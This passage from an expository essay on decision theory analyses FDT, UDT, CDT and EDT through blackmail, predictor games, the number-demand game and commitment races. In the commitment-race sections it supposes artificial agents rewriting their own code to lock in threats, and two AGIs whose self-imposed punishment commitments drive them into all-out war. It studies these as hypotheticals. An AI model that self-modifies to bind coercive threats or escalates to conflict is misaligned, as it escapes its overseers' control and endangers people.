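| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is the only ratifiable choice. If the man is sure he will go there, he can expect the gas to be in the other cities, and torture is better than death. If he chooses Aleppo, he will wish he had chosen Damascus, and vice versa. An EDT agent goes to Aleppo or Damascus and loses about 1, while an agent that insists on a ratifiable choice goes to Homs and loses about 20.

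Schwarz is unsure what to say about this. A determined two-boxer could defend going to Homs as making the best of a bad situation that Dionysos has already arranged. But Dionysos made the situation bad because he expected the man to reason this way, and he could make it even worse for anyone he expects to do so. A causal theorist who doesn't want to be this easy to exploit probably has to allow some choices that aren't ratifiable.

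### A predictor that responds to expectations

So far the predictors have responded to what an agent does or how it chooses. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, Omega responds only to what the agent expects. There are two boxes, and one of them contains a toy monkey that will clang its cymbal in an hour. Just before then, the agent forms its final estimate p of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Omega has already predicted p and put the monkey in the first box with probability q, where

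- q = p/2 if p is above 0
- q = 1 if p is 0, or if the agent has no estimate

No estimate can be correct. Any positive estimate is twice as high as it should be, and if the agent settles on 0, the monkey is certain to be in the first box. An agent that knows the rule will see that its positive estimate is too high, but if it halves the estimate, the new one will be too high as well.

The post's author calls this a no-win situation and compares it to Death in Damascus. But as a commenter points out, the agent can get as close as it likes to being right. An estimate of 0.2% is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the agent pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the monkey is in the first box and 0 if it isn't. The expected penalty for a positive p is

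q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p/2

so an estimate of 0.2% costs only 0.001. There is no best estimate, because any positive number is worse than a smaller one and 0 itself brings a penalty of 1. An agent that treats its estimate as something to choose, as a UDT agent can, will pick a very small number and stop there. An agent that insists on believing whatever its evidence supports can't stop anywhere.

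Omega's rule has no correct answer only because it jumps at 0. If q changed smoothly with p, at least one estimate p would equal q, and the agent could choose it.

Omega could be much more effective with a different jump. Suppose he puts the monkey in the first box whenever p is at most 50% and in the second whenever p is higher. The best estimate is then 50%, with a penalty of 0.25. No rule could force a higher penalty, because an estimate of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 wherever the monkey is. This is the maximin value again, and here a private coin doesn't improve on it. If the agent chose between estimates of 0 and 100% by tossing a coin Omega couldn't foresee, the agent would be completely wrong half the time, and the average penalty would be 0.5.

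## Blackmail: threats chosen by predicting who will pay

The seller with the two boxes makes money only from CDT agents, but a blackmailer can take money from EDT agents as well. She predicts who will pay, threatens only those people, and lets them see the threat before they choose.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a blackmailer has learned a secret that would cost the agent $10,000 if it came out. She can demand $1,000 for keeping quiet, but sending the letter costs her $10 in effort and risk. If q is her predicted chance of payment, D is her demand and c is the cost of making the threat, she gains by sending the letter when

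q × D > c

Here the blackmailer sends a letter if q is above 1%. She doesn't send one to an agent she is certain will refuse, but she does send one to an agent that merely seems stubborn.

Many threats would also hurt the blackmailer if she had to carry them out. If that costs her a further k, the threat is worth making only when

q × D > c + (1 − q) × k

In Mechanical Blackmail, a problem described by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. The problem is adapted from one in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), where an AI researcher threatens a rich stock-trading program with a computer virus. The virus will cost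 each of them at least $150 million unless the trading program pays $100 million within a day.

| Threat | Demand | Cost of sending | Cost of carrying it out | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | $1,000 | $10 | $0 | 1% |
| Virus | $100 million | about $0 | $150 million | 60% |
| Program | $1,000 | about $0 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The last column applies to a blackmailer who cares only about her average winnings. A cautious one would want to be surer that the agent will pay, as the researcher with the virus does. In the last two cases, a machine carries out the threat. If the blackmailer could choose whether to carry it out, the agent could refuse to pay and expect her to back down, since going ahead would only hurt her.

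### After the threat arrives

A CDT agent holding the $1,000 letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $10,000, and pays.

An EDT agent normally pays too. Before any letter came, learning that it was going to refuse would have been good news, because blackmailers leave refusers alone. But once the letter has come, the agent expects to lose $10,000 if it refuses and $1,000 if it pays, whatever the blackmailer predicted.

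A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best before any letter is sent. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a policy of paying brings a letter and costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing avoids both. The agent would therefore refuse, even after receiving a letter. An FDT agent also refuses, because it reasons that if its decision procedure output "refuse", the blackmailer would not have written. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a chance to commit in advance to refusing.

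EDT agents will also pay when nobody is threatening them. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He writes to ask for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true:

- there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or
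- there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

His letter explains all this, so an EDT agent reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. CDT, UDT and FDT agents all refuse and lose an average of $0.6 million, all of it from the occasional scandal.

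### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Refusing to pay protects the agent only from blackmailers who threaten only those they expect to pay. Suppose every blackmailer threatens known payers, and a share s of blackmailers also threatens known refusers and carries out the threat. If the demand is $1,000 and the threatened harm is $10,000, a payer loses $1,000 to each blackmailer, while a refuser loses an average of $10,000 × s. Refusing is therefore better only if s is below 0.1.

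| Share who also threaten refusers | Payer loses | Refuser loses | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| 5% | $1,000 | $500 | Refuses |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Indifferent |
| 20% | $1,000 | $2,000 | Pays |

In general, a UDT agent refuses only if s is below the demand divided by the harm, so small demands are the hardest to refuse. A responsive blackmailer can exploit this. If 5% of blackmailers would threaten refusers at any price, the agent refuses to pay $1,000 but pays $400, so the responsive blackmailer asks for $400.

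The agent does better if it can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart and pay only those who would have threatened it anyway. This costs $1,000 × s on average, or $50 when s is 5%. The others then have a reason to pretend that they would have threatened it anyway too.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

A refuser also suffers when a blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who makes this mistake about 0.09% of refusers. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows that this is one of the mistakes. At an error rate above 0.1% it would pay. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

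The blackmailer's errors hurt refusers more when threats are cheap to send. Suppose half of all victims are payers and the blackmailer correctly predicts 95% of each group. Of those she expects to refuse, 5% will pay, so a letter to one of them brings in $50 on average. If a letter costs $10, she should write to everyone. Refusers then get as many letters as payers and lose ten times as much from each. She would have to be more than 99% accurate before she stopped writing to people she expected to refuse, so a committed refuser is safer with a highly accurate blackmailer than with one who is guessing.

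If the letter costs $100 instead, she writes only to people she expects to pay. Refusers get a letter 5% of the time and lose $500 on average, while payers get one 95% of the time and lose $950. But with these errors, refusing is the better policy only if less than about 4.8% of blackmailers threaten everyone, a lower limit than before.

When the threat is expensive to carry out, an agent with a private coin can protect itself more cheaply. The blackmailer with the program needs a 99.9% chance of payment, so an agent that pays only 99% of the time makes the threat a bad bet for her, provided that she can foresee these odds but not how the coin will land. If she starts the program by mistake, this agent loses an average of $10,990, compared with $1,000,000 for an agent that always refuses. Randomizing barely helps against the $10 letter, because the agent has to refuse at least 99% of the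 time.

### "Two can play that game"

If a victim can commit to refusing, perhaps a blackmailer can commit to ignoring the refusal. Forum discussions usually illustrate this with a story about a Countess and a Baron who are having an affair. Each loses 100 if the affair becomes public, and the Countess can pay the Baron 10 for his silence. The Baron chooses one of four tactics, and the Countess then responds to his choice.

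| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair unless she pays | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal the affair only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

If she treats his tactic as fixed, he picks the first. He could even add a threat to burn down his own palace, since he expects her to pay and so never to have to do it. Here the Baron is the Stackelberg leader and the Countess is the follower.

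The Countess can reverse the roles by committing never to pay. A Baron who predicts this and chooses his best reply will stay silent, and both get 0. The objection is that the Baron can also commit to making threats, regardless of how he predicts each victim will respond. Refusing then costs the Countess 100, while paying would have cost her only 10.

Defenders of refusal reply that the two commitments differ. If the Countess's commitment works, she never has to act on it. The Baron loses 100 every time a victim refuses and gains only 10 when one pays, so he would do better to drop his commitment unless more than ten in eleven pay. His commitment can also go wrong with people who would have paid. In one episode, he tells an acolyte to publish the couple's letters unless the Countess hands over a vase. A servant breaks the vase, and the acolyte publishes the letters anyway.

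The reply is much weaker when threats are cheap. Someone who sends letters that cost $10 each and demand $1,000 profits if more than one victim in a hundred pays, so she loses very little by ignoring individual predictions. The reply may also fail if other victims are watching. If exposing one refuser costs the Baron 100 but frightens eleven other people into paying 10 each, he comes out ahead. It fails completely against someone who enjoys exposing people or can sell the secret to a newspaper for more than the victim would pay.

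Even an expensive commitment can work if the Countess learns of it before she has settled on a policy. Under CDT and EDT, she should then pay. Under UDT, whether she should pay depends on why the Baron committed himself. If he did so because he predicted that she would give in, a policy of refusing would have prevented the commitment, so she should refuse. If he would have committed himself whatever her policy, she should pay.

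One commenter on the story suggests that the Countess could build this into her policy. She would pay only blackmailers who would threaten even someone certain to refuse, and she would exclude any who had become that way, or been made that way by someone else, to exploit the exception. This seems right if she can carry it out, but she has to know the Baron's history as well as his present intentions, and he has to know that she knows it. If each instead tries to settle on a policy before looking at the other's, they are in a commitment race, and she may refuse and he may expose her, which neither of them wanted.

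The Countess's brother, an Archduke, could also help by announcing that he will shoot the Baron if the Baron blackmails her. This makes blackmail unattractive to the Baron even if he is sure that she would pay, but it won't stop him if he has already bound himself to go ahead.

### Schwarz's objection

The best-known criticism of FDT's advice comes from Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his reasons for finding it unconvincing. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone with a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer who will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will certainly never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't build a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT says to refuse, because people who refuse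 are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the threat.

A commenter pointed out that FDT will pay $1 if the blackmailer makes enough unconditional threats, and that the theory determines how many is enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, an FDT agent refuses only if fewer than one refuser in 100,000 receives the threat. Schwarz accepted this but replied that some highly reliable blackmailers do meet that standard, and that FDT still advises accepting ruin rather than paying them a dollar. His example still works, but the blackmailer has to be a far better predictor than "extremely reliable" would normally suggest.

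Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents may do better on average than selfish CDT agents, because they receive fewer threats. But he doubts that this is the right test, and would rather compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. Among agents who have already received the $1 threat, CDT agents lose a dollar, while FDT agents lose everything. FDT's defenders will say that this test leaves out the main benefit of refusing, which is that the threat usually never comes. Using either test means assuming an answer to the disputed question of whether the way an agent came to face a choice can bear on what it should choose. Schwarz acknowledges that he can't prove his view from premises both sides accept.

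Another commenter tries to avoid this standoff by arguing that a person who seems to be receiving a threat might be only a hypothetical version of themselves that the blackmailer is considering, in which case refusing prevents the real threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The argument works better if the blackmailer predicts by running conscious simulations of people. Even then, it doesn't settle what a CDT agent should do about the $1,000 letter, assuming the agent cares only about the real person's losses. If the agent expects to refuse, it should conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation, since real refusers get no letters, and so it has good reason to refuse. If the agent expects to pay, it should think it equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Refusing would then save $1,000 if it is the simulation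 but cost an extra $9,000 if it is real, so it has good reason to pay.

Schwarz also thinks an easier way to build an agent that blackmailers leave alone is to change what it cares about. If a CDT agent would rather expose its blackmailer than give in to her, refusing has the best consequences by its own values. In the $1,000 example, it would have to value its pride at more than $9,000. A blackmailer who can see this doesn't send a threat. Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent that cares what happens to other people and, where needed, has a vengeful streak. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such cases almost never arise.

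A commenter objected that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and its strategies. Pride also has a practical drawback, because a proud agent keeps refusing even when more than 10% of blackmailers threaten refusers, while a UDT agent with ordinary goals would start paying. Someone could adjust the pride to avoid this, but they would first need to work out the best policy, which is what UDT does.

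Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, extends his complaint to choices made by someone else. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Yet he already exists, just as the victim has already received the threat. A commenter objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice unless his own existence also depended on what FDT recommends. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. FDT doesn't specify how closely two choices must match before an agent should treat them as one, so it is hard to say who is right.

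This is part of a larger gap in the theory. An FDT agent has to ask what would be true if its decision procedure gave a different output from its actual one, even though that is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out what depends on that output as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The question is especially odd in blackmail cases because, as Schwarz notes, FDT judges refusing mainly by situations in which nobody has threatened the agent and it has nothing to refuse.

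### A theory of commitment

Both sides agree that an agent who can bind itself before the prediction should bind itself to refuse. The commitment reading of FDT, discussed earlier with the transparent boxes, builds on this by treating FDT and UDT as theories of how an agent should bind its later self, even if that self will then have to act irrationally. Since nobody can list every situation in advance, the proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

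A victim who refuses to pay $1 because of this commitment needn't believe that refusing changes the past. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds a similar view, that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they don't know whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for ignoring two close relatives of FDT, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory and David Gauthier's account in *Morals by Agreement*.

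The reading removes much of the quarrel over the word "rational", but its advice still differs from FDT's in some cases. Suppose a blackmailer makes her prediction on Monday about someone who has never thought about blackmail. The victim learns about the general commitment and adopts it on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. The commitment came too late to affect the prediction, so a causal theorist who wanted to commit only where committing helps would exclude this letter. FDT would include it, because the prediction depended on how the victim would reason, whether or not they had already committed. The proposal's author replies that hardly anyone has predicted people closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true of human victims, but it may not be true of a program whose source code the blackmailer has read.

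People may also be unable to keep such a commitment. Refusing to pay $1,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss takes stubbornness, but keeping the same commitment in the Bomb case means burning to death.

### Threats and hard bargains

An agent that refuses threats still wants to trade, so it needs a way to tell threats from trades. One common test compares the agent's options with a default, which is what would have happened if the other party had left the agent alone. A threat leaves the agent with two options that are both worse than the default, while a trade includes at least one that is better. This test works for the blackmail letter, but people often disagree about what the default is. If a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, the offer is better than having him walk away. It still feels like extortion, because most people think the default is that he saves the child.

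A test based on predictions avoids some of this. The agent asks whether it would be better off if the other party knew it would refuse. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and wants $10 to turn it down. With the same noise and the same price, his offer could be a trade or a threat, depending on why he plays the music. If he likes it loud, he would keep playing it even if he knew the agent would refuse, so the agent would be no better off and the offer is a trade. If he plays it only to make people pay, he would stop once he knew the agent never pays, so the offer is a threat.

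*semi open thread blackmail*, a forum post that collects borderline examples, describes a carmaker who has agreed to build a car for £100 under a contract that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The carmaker then commits to painting the car green, at a loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. By the prediction test this is a threat, because he would use black paint for a buyer he knew would refuse, although it is within the terms of the contract and one could call it tough negotiation over an unsettled detail. The threat is risky because carrying it out costs him an extra £149, so he needs to be about 94% sure that the buyer will pay.

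The prediction test has trouble with ordinary haggling. In another episode of the story, the Baron has a sandal that the Countess wants. He would profit by selling it for 19.99 silver pieces, but he commits to accepting no less than 20 by ordering his acolyte to kill his prized kangaroo if he sells for less. The Countess is better off if he knows that she will trade with him, but she is also better off if he knows that she won't pay more than 19.99. So under the test, the sale counts as a trade, but the demand for the last hundredth of a silver piece counts as a threat.

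The same reasoning applies to any price above the lowest the Baron would accept. If the Countess treats every such demand as a threat, she should refuse all of them. But the Baron can reason the same way about every offer below the most she would pay. Suppose he would sell for 20 and she would pay up to 50. If each refuses to give the other more than a small part of the 30 they would gain from a sale, there is no sale. To avoid this, they need some idea of a fair price, or at least of which demands to treat as normal, and the prediction test doesn't provide that.

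## The number-demand game: when a simple commitment beats a better predictor

Agreeing on a fair price gets harder when one bargainer can predict the other, and the better predictor may get less. Soares and Fallenstein give an example, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

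The machine follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate anyone and knows little about UDT, but he has heard that the machine is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the machine will predict this and write 1, because 1 is then the most it can get. So he writes 9 and gets $9, and the machine writes 1 and gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

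### Why foresight hurts here

If the human writes any number m from 1 to 9, the machine does best by writing 10 − m. The human therefore chooses the split, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game. Nobody gave him the first move, but the machine's foresight has the same effect as letting it see his number before it writes its own. (He stops at 9 because a machine that foresees 10 gets nothing whatever it writes, and so has no reason to write 0.)

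The human profits because the machine is a responsive predictor, which treats his number as fixed and chooses the best reply. Accuracy alone wouldn't hurt the machine. If it had predicted 9 just as accurately but had committed itself to writing 5, he would have got nothing, and if he had known about the commitment, he would have written 5 too.

Writing 9 can be his better choice even if the machine is imperfect. Suppose it predicts his number with probability r and writes 5 otherwise. Writing 9 then earns him $9r on average, while writing 5 earns him a certain $5, so 9 is better if r is above 5/9, or about 56%.

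An EDT agent in the human's place writes 9, because writing any number up to 9 is strong evidence that the machine has written a number low enough to allow it. A UDT agent also writes 9. A CDT agent holds the machine's number fixed, so its choice depends on what it already expects to do. If it expects to write 9, it thinks the machine has written 1, which makes 9 its best reply. In the same way, 5 is its best reply if it expects to write 5, because it then thinks the machine has written 5. CDT permits either choice, but a CDT agent that could bind itself before the forecast would commit to 9.

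*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, shrinks the range to 0 to 3, so the players are effectively choosing between 1 and 2. Two players who write 1 get $1 each, two who write 2 get nothing, and otherwise each gets what it wrote. Writing 2 against the predictor earns more on average than writing 1 if she is right more than half the time. A commenter pointed out that this game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, more than the prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve, just as the best reply to 2 is 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect.

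Another commenter observed that God would lose at Chicken, because God would see that you had committed to driving straight. A rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver for a similar reason.

To foresee that the machine will write 1, the human needs to know only that it replies as well as it can to whatever it predicts, whereas the machine has to work out his actual number. This answers an objection in the same discussion that the human must be an excellent predictor too. Against an opponent with a more complicated way of choosing, he would have no idea what to write.

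### A strong agent and a weak predictor

*Agent simulates predictor* is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent and has to reason about it in general terms, but the agent can simulate the predictor. It does so, learns whether box B is full, and takes both boxes, since that brings $1,000 more either way. The predictor can work out that an agent like this will take both, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1 million.

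The predictor now plays the role that the human had in the number game. She reaches a simple conclusion about a stronger reasoner, who discovers it and treats it as fixed. The predictor gains nothing from this, but the stronger reasoner still loses.

A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the simulation. An EDT agent that has run the simulation also takes both, because it knows what is in box B as if the box were transparent. UDT was supposed to handle transparent boxes, since a UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. But the first versions of UDT set aside only what the agent observed, and here the agent learns what is in the box by calculating.

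Soares and Fallenstein describe one such version, proof-based UDT. The agent has a description of its environment and of its own program. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that it can prove would lead to each one, and follows the first policy it finds. If a blackmailer predicts perfectly, for example, the agent first looks for a policy that it can prove would cost it nothing. It can prove this about refusing but not about paying, so it refuses.

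Soares and Fallenstein point out that this procedure has its own problems. It requires an agent that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. It may also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", although "High" would earn more. One can prove that it never outputs "Medium", and because a false assumption implies anything in logic, one can also prove that outputting "Medium" leads to the best outcome. The procedure may then identify "Medium" as the program's best choice. An agent evaluating itself avoids this problem, because if it proved that it wouldn't follow some policy, it would follow that policy, which is a contradiction.

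*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that proof-based UDT can take one box or two, depending on whether the agent or the predictor can follow the other's reasoning. The paper uses two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and the stronger standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

In one case, the predictor searches through every proof in Peano arithmetic and fills box B if she finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent searches only short proofs, but in set theory, so it can prove that the predictor will find such a proof if and only if it takes one box. It can then prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that any action leads to more. It therefore takes one box, the predictor finds a proof of this, and box B is full.

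In the other case, which follows a model of Slepnev's, the predictor has the stronger axioms and a limited search, while the agent has the weaker axioms and unlimited time. The agent can follow the predictor's search to its end and prove what is in box B:

- If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and taking one leads to nothing, and takes both.

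The predictor can work through the same two possibilities. She proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty.

A commenter noted that the agent in this second case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right not to rely on her. But the agent knows exactly what the predictor has done, and an agent that had decided to take only one box without checking would have received a million dollars.

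One possible remedy is for the agent to decide on one box before it simulates the predictor, in a way the predictor can follow. *Notes on can you control the past* distinguishes an agent from its decision algorithm, and points out that a predictor can reason accurately about the algorithm without simulating the whole agent. An agent can make this easier by reducing its problem to a simple, abstract one and keeping incidental details, such as the feel of the wind, out of its decision.

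The remedy works only on a predictor who would have responded to the decision, not on one who leaves box B empty for everybody. The agent therefore needs to learn which kind of predictor it faces, but it must commit to a choice before it learns what she has done.

### When the machine commits first

A commenter on the smaller number game suggested that the machine would do better if it modified itself to always write 9. A UDT agent shouldn't have to modify itself, because "always write 9" is one of the policies it can choose. Whether that policy is good depends on what the human knows.

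| Machine's policy | If the human knows the policy | If the human assumes it will write the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Write the best reply | Human $9, machine $1 | Human $9, machine $1 |
| Always write 5 | Human $5, machine $5 | Both $0 |
| Always write 9 | Human $1, machine $9 | Both $0 |

The human in Soares and Fallenstein's story belongs in the last column. He doesn't quite know how UDT works, and would write 9 whatever the machine's policy. UDT is right to write 1 against him. But suppose the machine is likely to meet many different humans, and a share k of them will learn its policy and write the best reply. Always writing 9 then earns it an average of 9k dollars, which is more than $1 when k is above 1/9.

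The human can think the same way about the machine. Suppose each player can either commit to 9 or wait and write the best reply to what the other has done. If both wait, they split the money evenly. Committing earns $9 instead of $5 against a player who waits, but nothing instead of $1 against a player who commits. If each commits with probability x, committing earns 9(1 − x) dollars on average and waiting earns x + 5(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.8, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits 80% of the time. Both commit in 64% of games and get nothing, and each player averages $1.80, compared with the $5 each would get if both waited.

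### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's bad behaviour produced their options. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at the same moment.

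According to *The Commitment Races problem*, whether an agent commits first depends on which commitments it has already learned about when it makes its own. In the number game, the machine could write its 1 an hour before the human writes his 9 and still be the follower, because it has already predicted the 9. This makes thinking risky, since a player who works out what the other will do puts itself in the machine's position. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very much, although they would all be better off if everyone took longer.

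An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would see the collision coming and commit to something more sensible. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit comes early, before the agents are as wise as they will become. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an artificial agent could do so by altering its own code, and might also have less to fear from retaliation. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine her being able to commit herself to it. But he doesn't claim that disaster is the usual result, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

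Adopting UDT does not avoid the dangers of a commitment race. A UDT agent already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, so adopting UDT is like making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believed at the time. A UDT agent whose prior assigns a high probability to opponents giving way will drive straight in Chicken, and will crash if it meets another agent with a similar prior.

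Defenders of UDT reply that an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, because its policy already determines how it will use what it learns. If it would have done better not to know something, its policy can be to act as though it didn't. On this view, knowledge could harm it only if another agent punished it simply for having learned something, and was worse off for doing so.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A UDT machine can foresee the human's 9 and still write 5 if that was its policy, but it has to choose the policy. If its number depends on the human's, he can exploit it by writing 9, and if it doesn't, the machine gets nothing from people who would have written 9 anyway. Which policy is worse depends on whom the machine expects to meet. Two agents with different expectations can each choose the policy that looks best to them and both get nothing.

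The machine also can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, the other player can exploit the dependence. Otherwise, the machine is still relying on its prior.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because the other side may be getting more intelligent too. A Go player that improves will find it easier to beat a particular human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. But more intelligent agents may also find better ways to coordinate, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

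### Possibilities the agent hadn't considered

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked some possibilities. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of proposals that let an updateless agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop one such proposal for agents that think of new possibilities after choosing a policy.

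In a game of Chicken, a predictor moves first, having foreseen the policy of a driver called Alice. Alice loses 1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight on, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves after foreseeing that Alice will drive straight on whatever happens, so that is Alice's best policy against a normal predictor. But a "crazy" predictor never swerves. If Alice thinks there is a probability p that the predictor is crazy, she expects to lose 10p by never swerving. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor doesn't, she loses 1 for certain, because normal predictors will foresee this and drive straight on too. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 10%.

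Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans never to swerve. The possibility that the predictor is crazy occurs to her only when she sees it driving straight at her. A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan, but an open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have set p at 20%, she swerves.

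A normal predictor who foresees all this can drive straight to give Alice the idea. Alice then loses 1, although a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against this predictor. Macé and colleagues also consider a rule under which she ignores a new possibility if taking it into account would let others exploit her, but they prefer the version that allows some exploitation. With p at 20%, Alice loses an average of 2 by never swerving, so she would be giving up 2 to avoid losing 1.

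Macé and colleagues recognise that this doesn't end the race. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent might then have a reason to become closed-minded.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can make greed unprofitable without always refusing a greedy offer. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, so if the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets just under $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, slightly less than if he had asked for $5.

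The same method works for any demand d above 5. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/d.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer averages just under | Responder averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

The machine in the number game could use this policy too. If it foresees a 9, it writes 1 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise writes 5. Against a human who writes 9 regardless of the machine's policy, it averages about $0.56, compared with $1 from always writing the best reply. A human who knows the policy writes 5, so the machine gets $5. The policy therefore earns more than always writing the best reply if over 10% of humans know about it. Always writing 5 earns more than the best reply only if over 20% of humans know that the machine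 does so.

If slightly more than 12% of humans knew the machine's policy and always gave in to it, which is their best reply, the machine would earn even more by always writing 9. But humans can use the same defence against such a machine by writing 1 a little less than 5/9 of the time. The machine will then average less than $5 even from the humans who know its policy, so always writing 9 doesn't pay against them.

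The responder has to keep its randomising private. A proposer who could foresee the result would demand $6 whenever the responder would accept it and $5 otherwise, for an average of about $5.83. A CDT or EDT agent would also have to bind itself to the policy, since refusing the $6 demand means giving up $4.

### When the players disagree about what is fair

The responder's policy relies on a standard of fairness that the proposer may not share, but a small disagreement causes only a small loss. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6, while the responder thinks $5 is fair. The responder refuses about one time in six, so together they average about $8.33 instead of $10.

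Less flexible commitments can do much more damage. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial general intelligences each modify themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

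These two standards can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the players are dividing $10, but the second player has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.67 and the second $3.33, so each gets two thirds of the most they could have received. If each player demands their share under the standard they prefer, the demands total $11.67. If the second player instead accepts the demand for $6.67 with a probability just under 75%, the first player averages just under $5 and the second just under $2.50. This is worse for both than agreeing on either standard, but much better than a war.

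*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, at first argued that agents could resist influence by committing themselves before simulating each other. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal might at least prevent disaster when two agents have already made commitments that overlap a little.

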